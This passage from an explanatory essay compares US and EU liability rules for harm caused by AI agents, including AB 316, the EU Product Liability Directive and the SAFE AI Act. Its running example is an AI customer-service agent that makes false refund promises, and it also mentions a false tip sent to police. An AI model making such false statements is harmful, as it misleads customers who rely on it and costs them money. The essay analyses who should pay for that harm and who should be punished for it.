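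Similarly, the appliance company should tell the customer that the refund promise was false and that an AI agent made it, before she spends money relying on it. Fixing the agent without telling her would protect only later customers. If the duty to correct began only when the company discovered an error, the company could avoid the duty by never looking. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that Congress create duties to monitor, report and respond to harm, and the duty to monitor would prevent this. For a company that makes 10,000 statements a day, monitoring could mean reading a random sample every week and following up on complaints. If an employee confirms that a promise was false and still lets the customer rely on it, the falsehood becomes deliberate.

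### The law at the end of 2026

Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way of keeping AI safe, but that experts doubt existing US law covers agents that act on their own. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, also thinks the law needs to change before it can hold AI companies accountable for what their systems do.

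Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was partly to blame. AB 316 therefore leaves the categories of fault unchanged. The appliance company could not blame its agent for the two falsehoods that its check missed, but it could still defeat a negligence claim from the customers by showing that it had taken reasonable care.

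The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further but covers a narrower range of harm. For products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defect even if nobody proves it was at fault, and it cannot exclude this liability by contract. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if a company refuses. Medically recognised psychological harm counts as injury, but the directive excludes damage to property and data used for professional purposes. It also excludes purely financial losses, so it would not compensate a customer who loses $200 on a refund.

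False statements raise a further problem, because the directive's preamble says that information is not a product. In *Krone-Verlag* (2021), an Austrian newspaper's health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held, under the previous directive, that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An agent that gave the same advice might be treated differently, since software is now a product and the agent is meant to produce correct answers, but courts have yet to decide this. A claimant would also have to show a defect, and one error in 1,000 statements might not be enough.

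In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, to help people suing over AI under national fault rules. If a claimant proved fault, courts could in some cases have presumed that it caused the AI system's output. They could also have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The Future of Life Institute had criticised the proposal for relying on fault at all, but withdrawing it left people who lose only money with 27 sets of national rules and no help in proving what happened inside a company.

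In the United States, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists incident reporting and civil penalties, and says that states could adopt stronger protections.

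Liability for unintended actions does not depend on intent. Congress would still need to make clear whether a careful developer has a defence, because the rule is close to negligence with that defence and strict liability without it. The final text should also define "action", since a false tip sent to the police clearly looks like one but a wrong answer to a customer's question may not.

| Law or proposal | Status | Fault required | Does it help the two customers whom the check missed? |
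|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316 | In force | Whatever the claim already requires | Not if the claim depends on negligence |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies from 9 December 2026 | None, but the product must be defective | No, because they lost only money |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn | Whatever national law requires, with easier proof | It would not have, if the company took care |
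| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Not intent | Possibly, through a claim against the developer |

### Intent and punishment

Rules for AI agents should separate compensation from punishment, as with lawyers' false citations. Lawmakers can decide who pays for a customer's loss without considering whether the fault was deliberate, reckless or negligent. They can reserve those categories for deciding who deserves a penalty, which may end a manager's career or send her to prison.

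According to the blog post *AI liability Illinois bill could turn reports into immunity*, Illinois bill SB 3444 would let developers of frontier models avoid liability for disasters, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, developers must have published safety reports and not have acted intentionally or recklessly. The victims of a merely negligent developer would then bear the loss. Publishing safety reports is worth encouraging, but lower fines would be a better reward than immunity from compensating victims.

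California's law on punitive damages is a good model for rules on AI agents. A claimant must prove oppression, fraud or malice by clear and convincing evidence. An employer does not owe these damages just because an employee behaved badly. It can owe them if, for example, it knew in advance that the employee was unfit and employed them in conscious disregard of other people's rights or safety, or if it authorised or ratified what the employee did. In a company, the person who knew or approved must be an officer, a director or a managing agent.

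The same test works reasonably well if software replaces the employee. Suppose an executive has seen that half the agent's refund answers are false and keeps it running because refusing refunds saves money. She knew the agent was unfit, and she disregarded the customers' rights. If she learns of one false promise and tells staff to let the customer rely on it, she has ratified it. But if the company tested the agent, made the 5% check and corrected errors promptly, it should pay the two customers and should not be punished.

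Criminal penalties need even clearer proof. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. If legislators extend this approach to false statements, they should require proof that a particular person knew of the falsehood or consciously ignored a serious risk of it. Otherwise, an engineer could go to prison for a false statement that nobody wrote or could reasonably have prevented.
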